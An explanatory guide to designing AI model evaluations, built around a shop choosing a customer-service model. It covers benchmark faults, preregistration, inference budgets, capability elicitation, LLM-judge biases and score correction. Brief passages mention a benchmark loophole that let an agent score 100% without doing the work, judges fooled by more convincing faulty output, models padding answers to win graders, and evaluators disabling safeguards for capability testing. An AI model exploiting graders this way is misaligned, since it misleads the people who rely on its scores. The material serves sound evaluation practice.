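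The number of items limits how small a difference the evaluator can detect. Variety also matters because similar items share the same quirks. If someone generates 500 refund requests from ten templates, one confusing template makes 50 items confusing, so for many purposes the set is closer to ten items than to 500.

Contamination is harder to check from outside. The Network warns that models trained on a benchmark's contents, or even on its format, may score higher than they would on unseen data, and notes that keeping the questions or answers private reduces the risk. NIST has started a programme, AITE, that tests models on data they cannot have seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, it will begin with models that handle images as well as text. However, outsiders cannot inspect a private benchmark's items for errors. The shop's archive has an advantage here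 because its staff can read every message and the messages have probably never been public.

A score also needs a baseline for comparison. Without one, an evaluator can't tell whether 10% is strong or poor. The natural baseline for the shop is its own staff, answering the same messages under the same grading. The Network adds that baselines should be statistically robust, so one employee answering twenty messages isn't enough. Keller and colleagues say that many evaluations have no human or other non-AI baseline. An agent that does nothing, or one that guesses, is also a useful baseline. Scoring one takes almost no effort, and with τ-bench-Airline it would have exposed the problem before anyone compared real models.

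Item quality takes more work to check, and the Network recommends inspecting items by hand where possible. Zhu and colleagues suggest an automatic solver that completes each task correctly, to show that it can be done. They also recommend looking for odd patterns in pilot runs. If agents keep failing tasks that should be easy, those tasks may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on the hard tasks, they may have found a shortcut.

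An evaluation takes people's time as well as computing. Testing three models on 300 messages, with five trials per message, produces 4,500 conversations, and someone has to check a sample of the grading. The Network also advises evaluators to consider whether the benchmark works with all the systems they want to test, and whether others have published results on it that they could check their own against.

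### What automatic scoring leaves out

The Network warns that deciding to automate can push evaluators towards constructs that are easy for a machine to score and away from the one they care about. In the shop's case, a program can check the database to confirm that the refund went through, but it can't easily assess whether the customer understood why the refund was smaller than expected. If the shop scores only what the program can check, it replaces "handles the message well" with "makes the right entry in the database", possibly without anyone deciding to.

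The Network therefore wants evaluators to decide whether to automate as a separate design step, and to validate automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It suggests using automated evaluation as a baseline or a first screen, with periodic human review. The shop could use the program to check all the refunds and have staff rate a hundred of the replies.

### How often benchmarks are faulty

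Zhu and colleagues based their Agentic Benchmark Checklist on 17 widely used agent benchmarks, earlier reports of faults, methods from fields such as software testing, and their own experience building benchmarks. The checklist has three parts, which cover task validity, outcome validity and reporting. They scored ten of the most popular open benchmarks against it, giving one point for each item satisfied, and then designed experiments to confirm the faults they found.

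Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of the jobs. KernelBench, on which agents write low-level code for graphics processors, overestimated success by 31 percentage points because its random test inputs missed too many cases. In WebArena, faulty answer matching inflated performance by 5.2%. Zhu and colleagues report relative errors of up to 100%, which seems to mean that an entire reported score can be spurious.

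The SWE-Lancer result shows that a loophole exists, but not that published scores came from exploiting it. The ten benchmarks are also not a random sample. They are popular ones that leading developers used or academic conferences gave prizes to, so less prominent benchmarks are unlikely to be much better. The researchers also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and reduced its overestimation of performance by 33 percentage points, which security experts confirmed.

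Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used AI agents to audit benchmarks on a much larger scale. In their Auto Benchmark Audit, one agent gathers a benchmark's files and a second checks each task for faults in the instructions, environment and grading. A fault counts as major if it makes the task unsolvable and minor if someone with enough expertise could get around it. They applied the audit to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, taken from recent model releases and papers accepted at the NeurIPS 2025 conference.

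| Domain | Benchmarks | Tasks | Tasks with a major issue | Tasks with only minor issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| Medical | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Images and other media | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
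| Retrieving information | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| All | 168 | 34,285 | 25.7% | 15.1% |

Mathematics benchmarks do best, probably because numerical answers are easy to grade and need no special environment. Most of their major faults are in the wording of the questions. In safety benchmarks, about half the faults are in the grading, which often relies on another language model or an incomplete rubric. Anyone choosing a safety or medical benchmark therefore has particular reason to read the items first.

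These percentages come from an AI auditor, which makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared its findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had made independently. Of the 21 faults they had repaired, the auditor found 14 under strict matching, and 58% of its findings matched the maintainers' list. The 58% is a minimum, because the maintainers had not looked for every fault. On two scientific benchmarks with known faults, 50% and 41% of the auditor's findings matched strictly.

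If half the tasks the auditor flagged as major were false alarms and it missed a third of the truly faulty ones, about 19% of tasks would have a major fault. Even this rough correction is uncertain, because on Terminal-Bench 2 the auditor could also read records of agents' attempts, while for the large survey it read only the task files.

Wang and colleagues report that removing the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed how models ranked. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired Terminal-Bench 2.0, as described earlier, the order of agents hardly changed. These results don't necessarily conflict, because removing tasks leaves a smaller, different test, while repairing them keeps the whole set. In both cases, the original scores understated what the agents could do.

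### Fixing the plan in advance

An evaluator who has chosen benchmarks well can still go wrong by changing the selection after seeing results. Suppose a vendor compares its model with an equally good rival on five unrelated benchmarks. If each benchmark is as likely to favour one model as the other, there is about a 97% chance ($1 - (1/2)^5$) that the vendor's model will lead on at least one, and the vendor can publish only that result. An evaluator can also pick the scoring rule that gives the preferred result. Verma's two sensible-looking rules for finding the answer in a response gave scores 2.5 points apart.

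Preregistration guards against this. Before collecting any data, evaluators file their plan, including the analysis, somewhere that records the date. Medicine and psychology adopted it after researchers had buried unwelcome results or p-hacked, trying one analysis after another until something looked significant. Carro and colleagues see similar incentives in AI. They complain that recent reports from large developers include very little about why the developers chose their benchmarks, or whether they ran others and left them out.

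Several public documents support the idea. The Network's version includes reviewing and approving the experiments, and even draft results reports, before anyone sets up the model to be tested. The NIST draft compares documenting criteria in advance to preregistration, according to Manifund's *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a page for a project on proving that criteria came before results. Carro and colleagues say that RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) recommends it as a gold standard, but that such documents give few details on how to do it.

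PREP-Eval is meant to supply those details. It has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. Evaluators register at the end of the third phase, publicly or privately, and explain their choice of benchmark. Pilot tests come in the fourth phase. If a pilot exposes a fault, evaluators may change the plan as long as they document the change. The final report lists and explains every deviation.

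Critics commonly object that preregistration takes too much work at the start and prevents exploration. Carro and colleagues reply that most of this work has to be done anyway, and that it is cheaper to discover a shortage of test items before paying for the run. They also argue that evaluators can still explore, and that readers can then tell which analyses were planned and which came later. They accept that the full protocol is a poor fit for very short timelines, purely exploratory work and routine tests with settled methods.

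There is little direct evidence that PREP-Eval improves AI evaluations. Carro and colleagues illustrate it with six cases, but five are existing studies they fitted to the protocol afterwards and the sixth is hypothetical. Support for the protocol comes mostly from other fields, where, according to Carro and colleagues, preregistration tends to reduce false positives.

Researchers can also register a plan after they have seen the results. This is a bigger problem in AI than in medicine, because anyone can quickly and privately run a public benchmark on a public model, whereas a clinical trial is slow and hard to hide. Carro and colleagues think public registration discourages registering after the fact, because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan, but this helps only if someone reviews it.

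*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) closes the loophole by registering tests of models that do not exist yet. The researchers first ran 11 configurations on two tasks with 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered the datasets, configurations, rules for reading and excluding answers, and criteria for which future models would count. They then tested the six eligible models released afterwards. They could not have chosen the plan to suit those models' results, which did not exist when they registered it. The method suits researchers with a general question, but not a team that needs a model this month and can't wait for the next release.

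### Starting small without choosing the result

INESIA recommends starting with the light tests mentioned earlier and clearly stating the limitations in any report. Starting with light tests appears to conflict with preregistration, because they produce results before the full plan is fixed.

The conflict is real if those results influence a choice that favours one candidate. Suppose the shop tries twenty items from each of four benchmarks, sees that its manager's preferred model does best on one of them, and registers a plan to use that benchmark. The plan's date would be accurate, but the result would already have influenced the plan.

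A light test can serve most of its purposes without anyone knowing which candidate is ahead. The shop could try twenty messages on an older model it isn't considering, correct the faulty items and the grader, register the plan, and then test the three candidates on different messages. Testing the older model wouldn't show whether the benchmark is too easy for the candidates, so a colleague could run them on a few items and report only their combined average.

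Keeping the pilot results out of the final score matters more than the order of the steps. The study of future models ran its pilot before registering, while PREP-Eval puts pilots after registration. Carro and colleagues also describe a version for teams that work in short cycles. The team goes quickly through the first three phases, registers, collects comments and revises the plan before the full evaluation. For a small organization, a dated email stating the decision, the benchmark, the scoring rule and the threshold for buying would probably provide much of the benefit.

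The email should also state what result in the light test will lead to a deeper one. Otherwise it is tempting to stop testing only when the early results are welcome. A light test can also miss errors. If a model pays out a wrong refund in 5% of conversations, the chance of seeing none in twenty independent conversations is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. A clean result from twenty conversations is therefore weak evidence that the model can safely handle the shop's money unsupervised. The shop should choose the size of the light test based on the rarest error it cares about.

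In an earlier post on the Network's areas of agreement, the UK's AISI recommends quality assurance, such as analysing transcripts, even when resources are limited. The shop has only twenty conversations, so its staff can read them all.

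## Setting the test conditions and the grader

Once the furniture shop has its messages, it still has to decide what else each model receives with a message, which tools the model can use, how long it may work and how to grade the outcome. The Network applies the three principles it took from the NIST draft to these decisions. Comparability means that differences in scores reflect differences between the models, not the tests. External validity means that test conditions resemble real use, and cost control means balancing thoroughness against computing costs and staff time.

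It is hard to satisfy all three at once. Results would be most comparable if every model faced the same scripted customer, who sends the same second message whatever the first reply was. Real customers react to what they read, so the shop could have another language model play the customer. The candidates would then have different conversations, and one might get an easier set by luck. Running each message ten times instead of five would reduce some of that luck but double the bill. The shop could offset the increase by using half as many messages, but the test would cover a narrower range of what customers ask.

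The Network settles part of the conflict by grading every model the same way and choosing prompts and settings to suit the purpose of the evaluation. If the shop wants to switch models and keep its current prompt, it should test all three candidates with that prompt. If it is willing to do the work of setting up the model it chooses, it should test each candidate with a prompt tuned to that model.

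Separate tuning is fair only if each model gets similar attention. If an engineer spends two days on the manager's favourite and an hour on each rival, the scores partly measure the engineer's time. The shop could allow the same number of prompt revisions for each candidate. It could also test each candidate with a shared prompt and a tuned one, which doubles the number of conversations but shows how much of a candidate's lead depends on tuning.

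### The settings and what they change

Two settings used with temperature, top-k and top-p, limit which tokens the model can pick. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. A temperature of zero makes runs more alike, but if the shop plans to run its assistant at 0.7, it should test at 0.7, because customers will use it at that setting.

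More reasoning effort generally raises scores and costs, and the Network notes that the effect can be particularly strong in fields such as advanced mathematics. A token budget limits how much the model can read and write during one attempt, including its reasoning.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of larger budgets on six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, using up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the software reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it only confirmed that the answer was saved. The table gives the average gain over the largest budget that evaluators commonly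 use.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
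| HealthBench, hard part (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gained little partly because evaluators already give them large token budgets. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, but extra tokens hardly helped there either. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so each problem is worth more than 8 percentage points.

The gain on Humanity's Last Exam also depends on the scoring rule used by McFadyen and colleagues, who credited an attempt if any of its answers was right. The gain was 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points when it didn't. People who ask a model a hard question can rarely provide that feedback, so an evaluator interested in ordinary use should expect a smaller benefit from a larger budget.

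According to *More compute, more capability*, a post by the UK's AISI about related experiments, a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. In one test, a simulated attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a comparison at a small budget can make progress look slower than it is. Both publications recommend testing at several budgets and reporting the whole curve of score against budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

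A single run can be affordable even with a larger token budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes work with the security company Irregular, attempts capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. The expense comes from running many tasks several times. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, so an evaluation capped at that level would have recorded them as beyond the models' abilities.

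Irregular suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose 20 attempts at a small budget cost 50 cents each and one succeeds, so a success costs $10. At a medium budget, the attempts cost $2 each and ten succeed, or $4 per success. At a large budget, they cost $6 each and twelve succeed, or $10 per success. The medium budget is the most economical, and a business could reasonably stop there. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a determined attacker could succeed should pay for the large budget, because it produces two more successes. AISI has also released a tool, optstop, that keeps running tests where the estimates are still uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

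When several companies serve the same model, the choice of provider matters because they may allow different input lengths or use quantisation, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. The shop should test the service it intends to buy, and an evaluator should record which service they tested. A provider can also introduce faults when serving a model, which are a matter for debugging.

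Developers add safeguards that make models refuse some requests. The shop should leave them on, because its customers will encounter them. Someone who wants to know whether a model could help plan a cyberattack may need them off, since a refusal doesn't show whether the model has the ability. The Network asks evaluators to document and justify the choice, and to describe any attempts to get around the safeguards.

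Tools also change which ability a test measures. The question about the train tests whether the model can set up a sum and, if it has no calculator, whether it can do the arithmetic. For agents, the evaluator must also choose a scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to its tools, returns the results and determines when to stop. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold for every model. This kept the comparison even, but a scaffold built for a particular benchmark might have raised the scores further.

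Internet access can improve an evaluation's external validity but make its results harder to compare. People who use a model for research usually let it search the web, so testing it without access is artificial. But a model with a search engine may find the benchmark's answers, and the web changes between runs. The Network recommends disabling access where it isn't essential. Where it is essential, an evaluator could block the sites that contain the answers, although there may be copies elsewhere.

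### Testing the system that people will use

The shop's customers will use a system that combines the model with a connection to the order database, a search through the refund policy, filters on inputs and outputs, and perhaps a memory of earlier conversations. In its July 2026 post on testing such systems, Singapore AISI argues that a model with high scores on public leaderboards can still fail once a company builds it into a system like this. A general model that makes things up might invent a historical fact, while a customer service system might invent a refund policy, pay out the wrong refund or tell the customer that it has sent money when it hasn't.

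Each connection in an AI application is another place where something can go wrong. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives this as one reason for a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation thought that much existing work had focused on the safety of the underlying models and neglected the reliability of finished applications.

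Singapore AISI's advice, adapted from a starter kit by the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, is to start with the risks. The shop would list how the system could fail, how much damage each failure would do and which safeguards already deal with it. It would then build a test environment that matches the live one. Testers should reach the system the same way users do, with the same tools, filters and memory, and tools should return results in the same form as in live use. The environment must also be isolated so that tests don't trigger real refunds.

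The test messages should cover every topic and level of difficulty, with extra attention to risky cases. They should also vary as real customers do. Some customers will state exactly what they want, others will only hint at it, and a few will try to cheat.

The institute recommends grading how the system reached an outcome as well as the outcome itself. If the policy requires an identity check before every refund, the shop should verify that the check came first. But if several routes are acceptable, a grader that requires one sequence of tool calls will mark good work as wrong, so the shop should instead check milestones, such as whether the order ended in the right state. The shop should also compare what the system did with what it told the customer. For some failures, such as showing one customer another's address, the post advises that a single case should fail the test regardless of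 the average score, and that the shop should then fix the cause and test again.

Testing whole systems improves external validity but makes results harder to compare. The shop's result will depend on its own policy, filters and database, so other retailers can learn little from it about which model to buy. Singapore AISI accepts that results are difficult to compare across deployments and calls for shared reporting standards. Failures are also harder to trace. If the system refuses a valid refund, the model may have misjudged the case, or the search may have returned an outdated policy. Also testing the parts separately can show which one to repair.

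The advice draws on practical experience, and the post gives no figures on how often testing the whole system reverses a choice based on the model alone. The argument is still persuasive for a shop that is about to connect a model to its payments.

### Capability elicitation step by step

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) lists the main techniques for bringing out a model's ability. Evaluators can prompt the model to break a task into parts, give it tools, generate several answers and pick the best, build a scaffold that has the model revise its work, or have several copies of the model criticise each other. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

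The purpose of the evaluation limits which of these to use. The shop should try only what it could afford to run for every customer. An evaluator assessing possible misuse has to consider how much skill, knowledge and computing power different attackers have.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model can do on the 200 science questions from the first example. An evaluator following the Network's advice would proceed roughly as follows.

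1. Divide the questions at random into three sets with no overlap: 5 for exploration, 150 for tuning and 45 for the final evaluation. The Network suggests 2 to 5 items, 70 to 80% and 20 to 30% as a starting point. Questions that share a passage should stay in the same set. Nobody looks at the 45 until the end.
2. Try the 5 exploratory questions by hand and read every response. If the model writes "60 km/h" without a letter, correct the instructions.
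3. Run the plain setup on the 150 tuning questions to get a baseline.
4. Change the prompt, reasoning effort or tools, and run the 150 again. Record each change, the reason for it and its effect, including changes that made no difference. AISI's researchers report negative results to each other so that colleagues don't repeat them.
5. Fix the setup, run it on the 45 evaluation questions and report that score.

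If the evaluator dislikes the final score and revises the prompt to improve it, the 45 questions become tuning questions too. According to the Network, tuning on the data used for the final result is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

The mistake inflates scores even when tuning doesn't improve performance. For example, if twenty prompts all have a true success rate of 60%, each prompt's score on 150 questions has a standard error of 4 points. If the chance errors were independent, the best of the twenty scores would be about 67% on average. The real inflation would be smaller because all the prompts are tested on the same questions, but the best score would still partly reflect luck.

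Avoiding that error has a price. If the model gets 27 of the 45 evaluation questions right, its score is again 60%, but the standard error is now

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{45}} \approx 0.073$$

or 7.3 points instead of 3.5. The 95% interval runs from about 46% to 74%. If the evaluator treats the scores of two models as independent, they would have to differ by about 20 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Running each question more often reduces the variation between runs but doesn't add any questions.

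The Network says in a footnote that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more. It gives the example of a very large benchmark, where 70% would be far more than tuning needs. In a small benchmark, the questions used for tuning are badly needed for the final score. An evaluator who sets aside only 22.5% of the questions for the final score would need a benchmark of about 890 to have 200 left for it.

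For 200 questions, it probably makes more sense to swap the sizes of the two large sets, with 45 questions for tuning and 150 for evaluation. The standard error of the final score is then 4 points. Forty-five questions are enough to reveal that a third of the responses have no recognisable answer, which is the kind of fault that lowers the score most. Neither 45 nor 150 questions are enough to choose between two good prompts that differ by 2 points.

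Evaluators can also tune on a different benchmark of four-option science questions and keep all 200 questions for the final run. This works well for fixing format problems but less well for settings that depend on the content, because harder questions may need more reasoning, and only one of the two benchmarks may have been in the model's training data.

Evaluators who tune prompts automatically can also rotate the sets. They divide the questions into four groups of 50, tune on three and score the fourth, and repeat until every group has been scored. Every question then contributes to the score without having influenced the prompt used on it. Because each round may produce a different prompt, the score describes the tuning method rather than any single prompt. Rotation is unsuitable for tuning by hand because a person can't forget the questions they read in earlier rounds.

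### Rule-based graders and rubrics

The grader is the only part of the protocol that should be the same for every model, so its faults affect every score. A rule-based grader applies fixed checks, such as whether the refund in the database equals 40 pounds. It gives the same result each time and costs almost nothing, but it can't assess whether a reply explains the deduction clearly. People can, and Singapore AISI still considers human grading the most reliable option, but it is too slow for thousands of replies. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, can assess clarity and is fast enough for that many replies. The institute warns that judges can be inconsistent from run to run and may have the same biases as the system they grade. It recommends rules for objective criteria and a judge for the rest.

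A judge needs precise criteria. If the shop asks whether a reply is good, the judge has to decide what good means. The shop could instead ask whether the reply states the amount, gives the reason for any deduction and avoids promises that the policy doesn't allow.

*Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, UK institute, December 2024) describes a much more elaborate rubric. The evaluators asked models for laboratory instructions to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without spreading the new gene to other plants. Experts wrote a scale from 0 to 10 on which each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. The judge works upwards and stops at the first requirement that the answer fails. Plans that score 5 or more count as feasible. Since an answer that misses one early requirement gets a low score however good the rest is, the judge also awards partial credits from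 a flat list of requirements. It grades every answer ten times, and the evaluators take the median.

Human experts then checked a small sample of the answers that the judge had called feasible, and downgraded more than 70% of them. The rubric required the plan to name a particular carrier for the new gene, but the judge often accepted a generic one. Taking the median of ten gradings couldn't correct this, because the judge was lenient in the same way each time. The experts checked only answers that had passed, so they couldn't have found good answers that the judge had failed. The models are long out of date, but evaluators can still fix this kind of error by dropping the requirement, if the experts agree that it doesn't matter, or by stating in the rubric that a generic carrier is wrong.

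### Known biases of judges

When a judge compares two responses, their order can affect its choice. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks. They showed the judges each pair of responses in both orders, so a judge without position bias would choose each position 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while the small model Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away.

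Qwen was also among the most consistent judges when it regraded the same items, so anyone who tested it only by running it twice would have rated it highly. Evaluators can reduce the effect of position bias by presenting every pair in both orders, or they can grade each answer separately.

Judges can also favour longer answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a measurable bias towards answers padded with harmless filler, with a rate of about 0.13 even among the stronger judges and 0.55 for a very small model. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their judges. The methods probably explain the difference, since a judge can favour deliberately padded answers even when length and verdict are almost uncorrelated across ordinary ones. The bias matters if a model has learned to write long answers because graders score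 them higher.

Earlier research also found that judges favour their own output, so the shop shouldn't use one of its three candidates as the judge. Pencharz and colleagues suggest drawing graders from different model families.

A panel of judges helps less than it might seem because judges can make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 85% of the time, at three times the cost. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that, for panels of similar judges, predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points. Allowing for shared errors reduced the gap to less than 1 point.

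### Comparing the judge with people

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of how well models answer questions about statutes, checked a judge's grades against human grades. The judge and two of the paper's authors graded the same GPT-4o answers.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with the human graders on 88.3% of answers, but nearly all its errors went the same way. It often failed answers that were consistent with the facts but short on detail, so the model scored 62.1% with the judge and 72.0% with the human graders. The petunia judge was too lenient and this one was too strict, so evaluators can't assume in advance which way a judge will err.

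Two graders will agree on some answers by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each grader gave the same share of passes at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. In the legal study, $p_e$ is $0.621 \times 0.720 + 0.379 \times 0.280$, or about 0.55, so kappa is about 0.74. The two people reached 0.88 with each other, which is a useful comparison because evaluators can hardly expect a judge to agree with people more than people agree among themselves.

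Norman and colleagues emphasize the gap between raw agreement and kappa. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preferences, judges with about 85% raw agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Chance alone can't explain such a large drop, because 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 when two verdicts are equally common. The researchers left ties out of the raw figure, and if they included ties when calculating kappa, that probably explains much of the remaining gap. The comparison is still a good reason to ask how a published agreement figure treats ties.

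The sample must also come from the evaluator's own task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the verdicts depend on objective correctness. A judge's good record on chat conversations is therefore weak evidence of how well it will apply the shop's refund policy.

### When identical grading is unfair

*Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) changed the judge in a mathematics test and found that scores shifted while the order of the three models stayed fairly stable. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 59.6% and 69.2%, depending on the judge. Comparing one model's score under a lenient judge with another's under a strict one would be a mistake, and the paper recommends a fixed judge. Using the same judge for every model still doesn't guarantee comparability, because that judge can make more errors in favour of one model than another.

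Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct software repairs and 20% of faulty ones. The old version of an agent repairs 60% of bugs and the new one 62%. The judge passes 62% of the old version's repairs ($0.9 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 40$) and 63.4% of the new version's. The gap has shrunk from 2 points to 1.4 but still has the right sign. As long as both acceptance rates are the same for the two versions,

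$$\text{judged gap} = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \times \text{true gap}$$

where TPR is the share of correct work that the judge accepts and FPR the share of faulty work. Now suppose the new version's faulty repairs look more convincing, so that the judge accepts 30% of them. It passes 67.2% of the new version's repairs, and an improvement of 2 points looks like one of more than 5.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found this pattern in practice. He used 35 public sets of results from coding agents on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where the software's tests give a result that doesn't depend on a judge. Three judges each assessed 20 pairs of successive versions from these results, giving 60 comparisons. In eight, the judge's scores indicated an upgrade that the tests could not establish. The judges accepted more of an agent's failed repairs when the agent was more capable.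 Li saw the same association with eight configurations of a different agent on the same tasks.

He also compared two customer service agents. The benchmark's scoring, based on the final state of the database, put one agent 9 points ahead. One judge ranked the other agent higher because the judge penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark ignores. Whether that judge was wrong depends on what the evaluator wants. A shop that requires its staff to follow the procedure might prefer the judge's ranking, but it should make that choice when it writes the rubric.

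The tests that Li used as the reference can also pass faulty repairs, so the judges may have been right in a few of the cases counted as their errors. This seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though, because the judges' main error was accepting repairs that had failed the tests.

Evaluators can try to correct a judged score. If they know the two acceptance rates from a sample that people have graded, they can estimate the true success rate as

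$$\hat{p} = \frac{q - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

where $q$ is the share of answers that the judge passed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops a correction of this kind, with confidence intervals, and describes the assumption it makes about the judge as mild and realistic. But the acceptance rates have to come from somewhere, and it is tempting to reuse those from the previous model. In the invented example, the old rates turn the new version's 67.2% into 67.4%, when the true figure is 62%. The apparent improvement grows from 5.2 points to 7.4, so the correction has made the comparison worse. When Li reused old rates on the real agents, the error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

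*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators not to share one set of human grades across models by default. It recommends estimating the difference between TPR and FPR for each model, and treating a clear disparity in that difference between models as a warning against sharing.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Network suggests prediction-powered inference as another way to combine many cheap verdicts with a few human ones. The evaluator takes the judge's average over all the answers and adds the average difference between people and judge on a random sample that both have graded:

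$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(H_j - Z_j)$$

$Z$ is the judge's verdict on an answer and $H$ is the human verdict, each 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Suppose the judge grades replies to 3,000 different messages and passes 70%. Staff grade a random 100 of those replies and pass 64, while the judge passes 72 of the same 100. The judge's pass rate on that sample was 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate of the overall pass rate is 70% − 8 points = 62%.

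Using the judge's grades along with the staff's makes the estimate more precise. If staff and judge disagreed on 12 of the 100 replies, the standard error is about 3.5 points, compared with 4.8 from the staff's grades alone. Without the judge, staff would have had to grade about 190 replies to get the same precision. The sample has to be random, because if staff pick replies that look odd, the correction will apply to those replies and not to the rest.

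A judge can reduce the number of human grades needed by at most a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between its verdicts and the human ones. This factor is about five at a correlation of 0.9, but only 1.3 at 0.5.

The saving tends to be even smaller when comparing two similar models. They succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, so the difference between them comes from the few tasks that only one solves, and the judge has to grade those correctly. Li found that with 80 labelled tasks, adding a judge narrowed the interval for the difference by only 5%. The shop would therefore do best to choose among its three candidates by having staff grade all three models' replies to the same messages. With 80 messages, staff would grade 240 replies, which might take one person a few days. The grades would also give an acceptance rate for each model.

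## Writing the code, running the evaluation and keeping records

After choosing the prompts, settings and grader, the evaluator has to write code that implements them. The Network advises evaluators to follow ordinary software engineering practice by numbering each version of the code, dividing it into interchangeable modules and documenting it.

### Version numbers and comparable scores

The Network suggests semantic versioning, a numbering scheme that many programmers already use. In version 1.0.0, the first number changes when the evaluation's design changes significantly, the second when someone adds or adjusts something, and the third when someone fixes a bug. For the invented benchmark of 200 multiple-choice science questions, such changes might look like this:

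- Version 2.0.0 drops the four options, so the model has to write its own answer. Guessing rarely works any more, and scores from the two versions are not comparable.
- Version 1.1.0 adds 20 questions. The totals now cover different sets, but anyone with the item-level results can still compare models on the original 200.
- Version 1.0.1 corrects a grader that rejected "60 km/h" when the response gave no letter. The questions are the same, so the evaluator can regrade the saved responses without running the model again.

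A small change in the version number can accompany a large change in the score. If the corrected grader accepts 8 responses that the old one rejected, the score rises from 60% to 64%. Replacing the loosest of Verma's three rules for finding an answer would also count as a bug fix, although it would raise the score by more than 30 points.

Minor updates to real benchmarks can also change scores. Some agents score up to 12 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Buchanan and colleagues report the change in pass rate for each task, so readers can see where the increase came from. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a benchmark of how well models operate particle physics software, was corrected in version 1.2.1. One grader now accepts any valid name for an output folder, and another no longer penalises models for ignoring conventions that the task never stated.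 Either correction can turn a fail into a pass, even though the prompts and tasks stayed the same. The developers labelled the scoring rules separately and kept version 1.2 in a public archive, so anyone can still check the older results.

It is safest to compare scores only when the full version numbers match. If they differ, evaluators should regrade the older responses or rerun the older model under the new version.

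### Modules, tests and documentation

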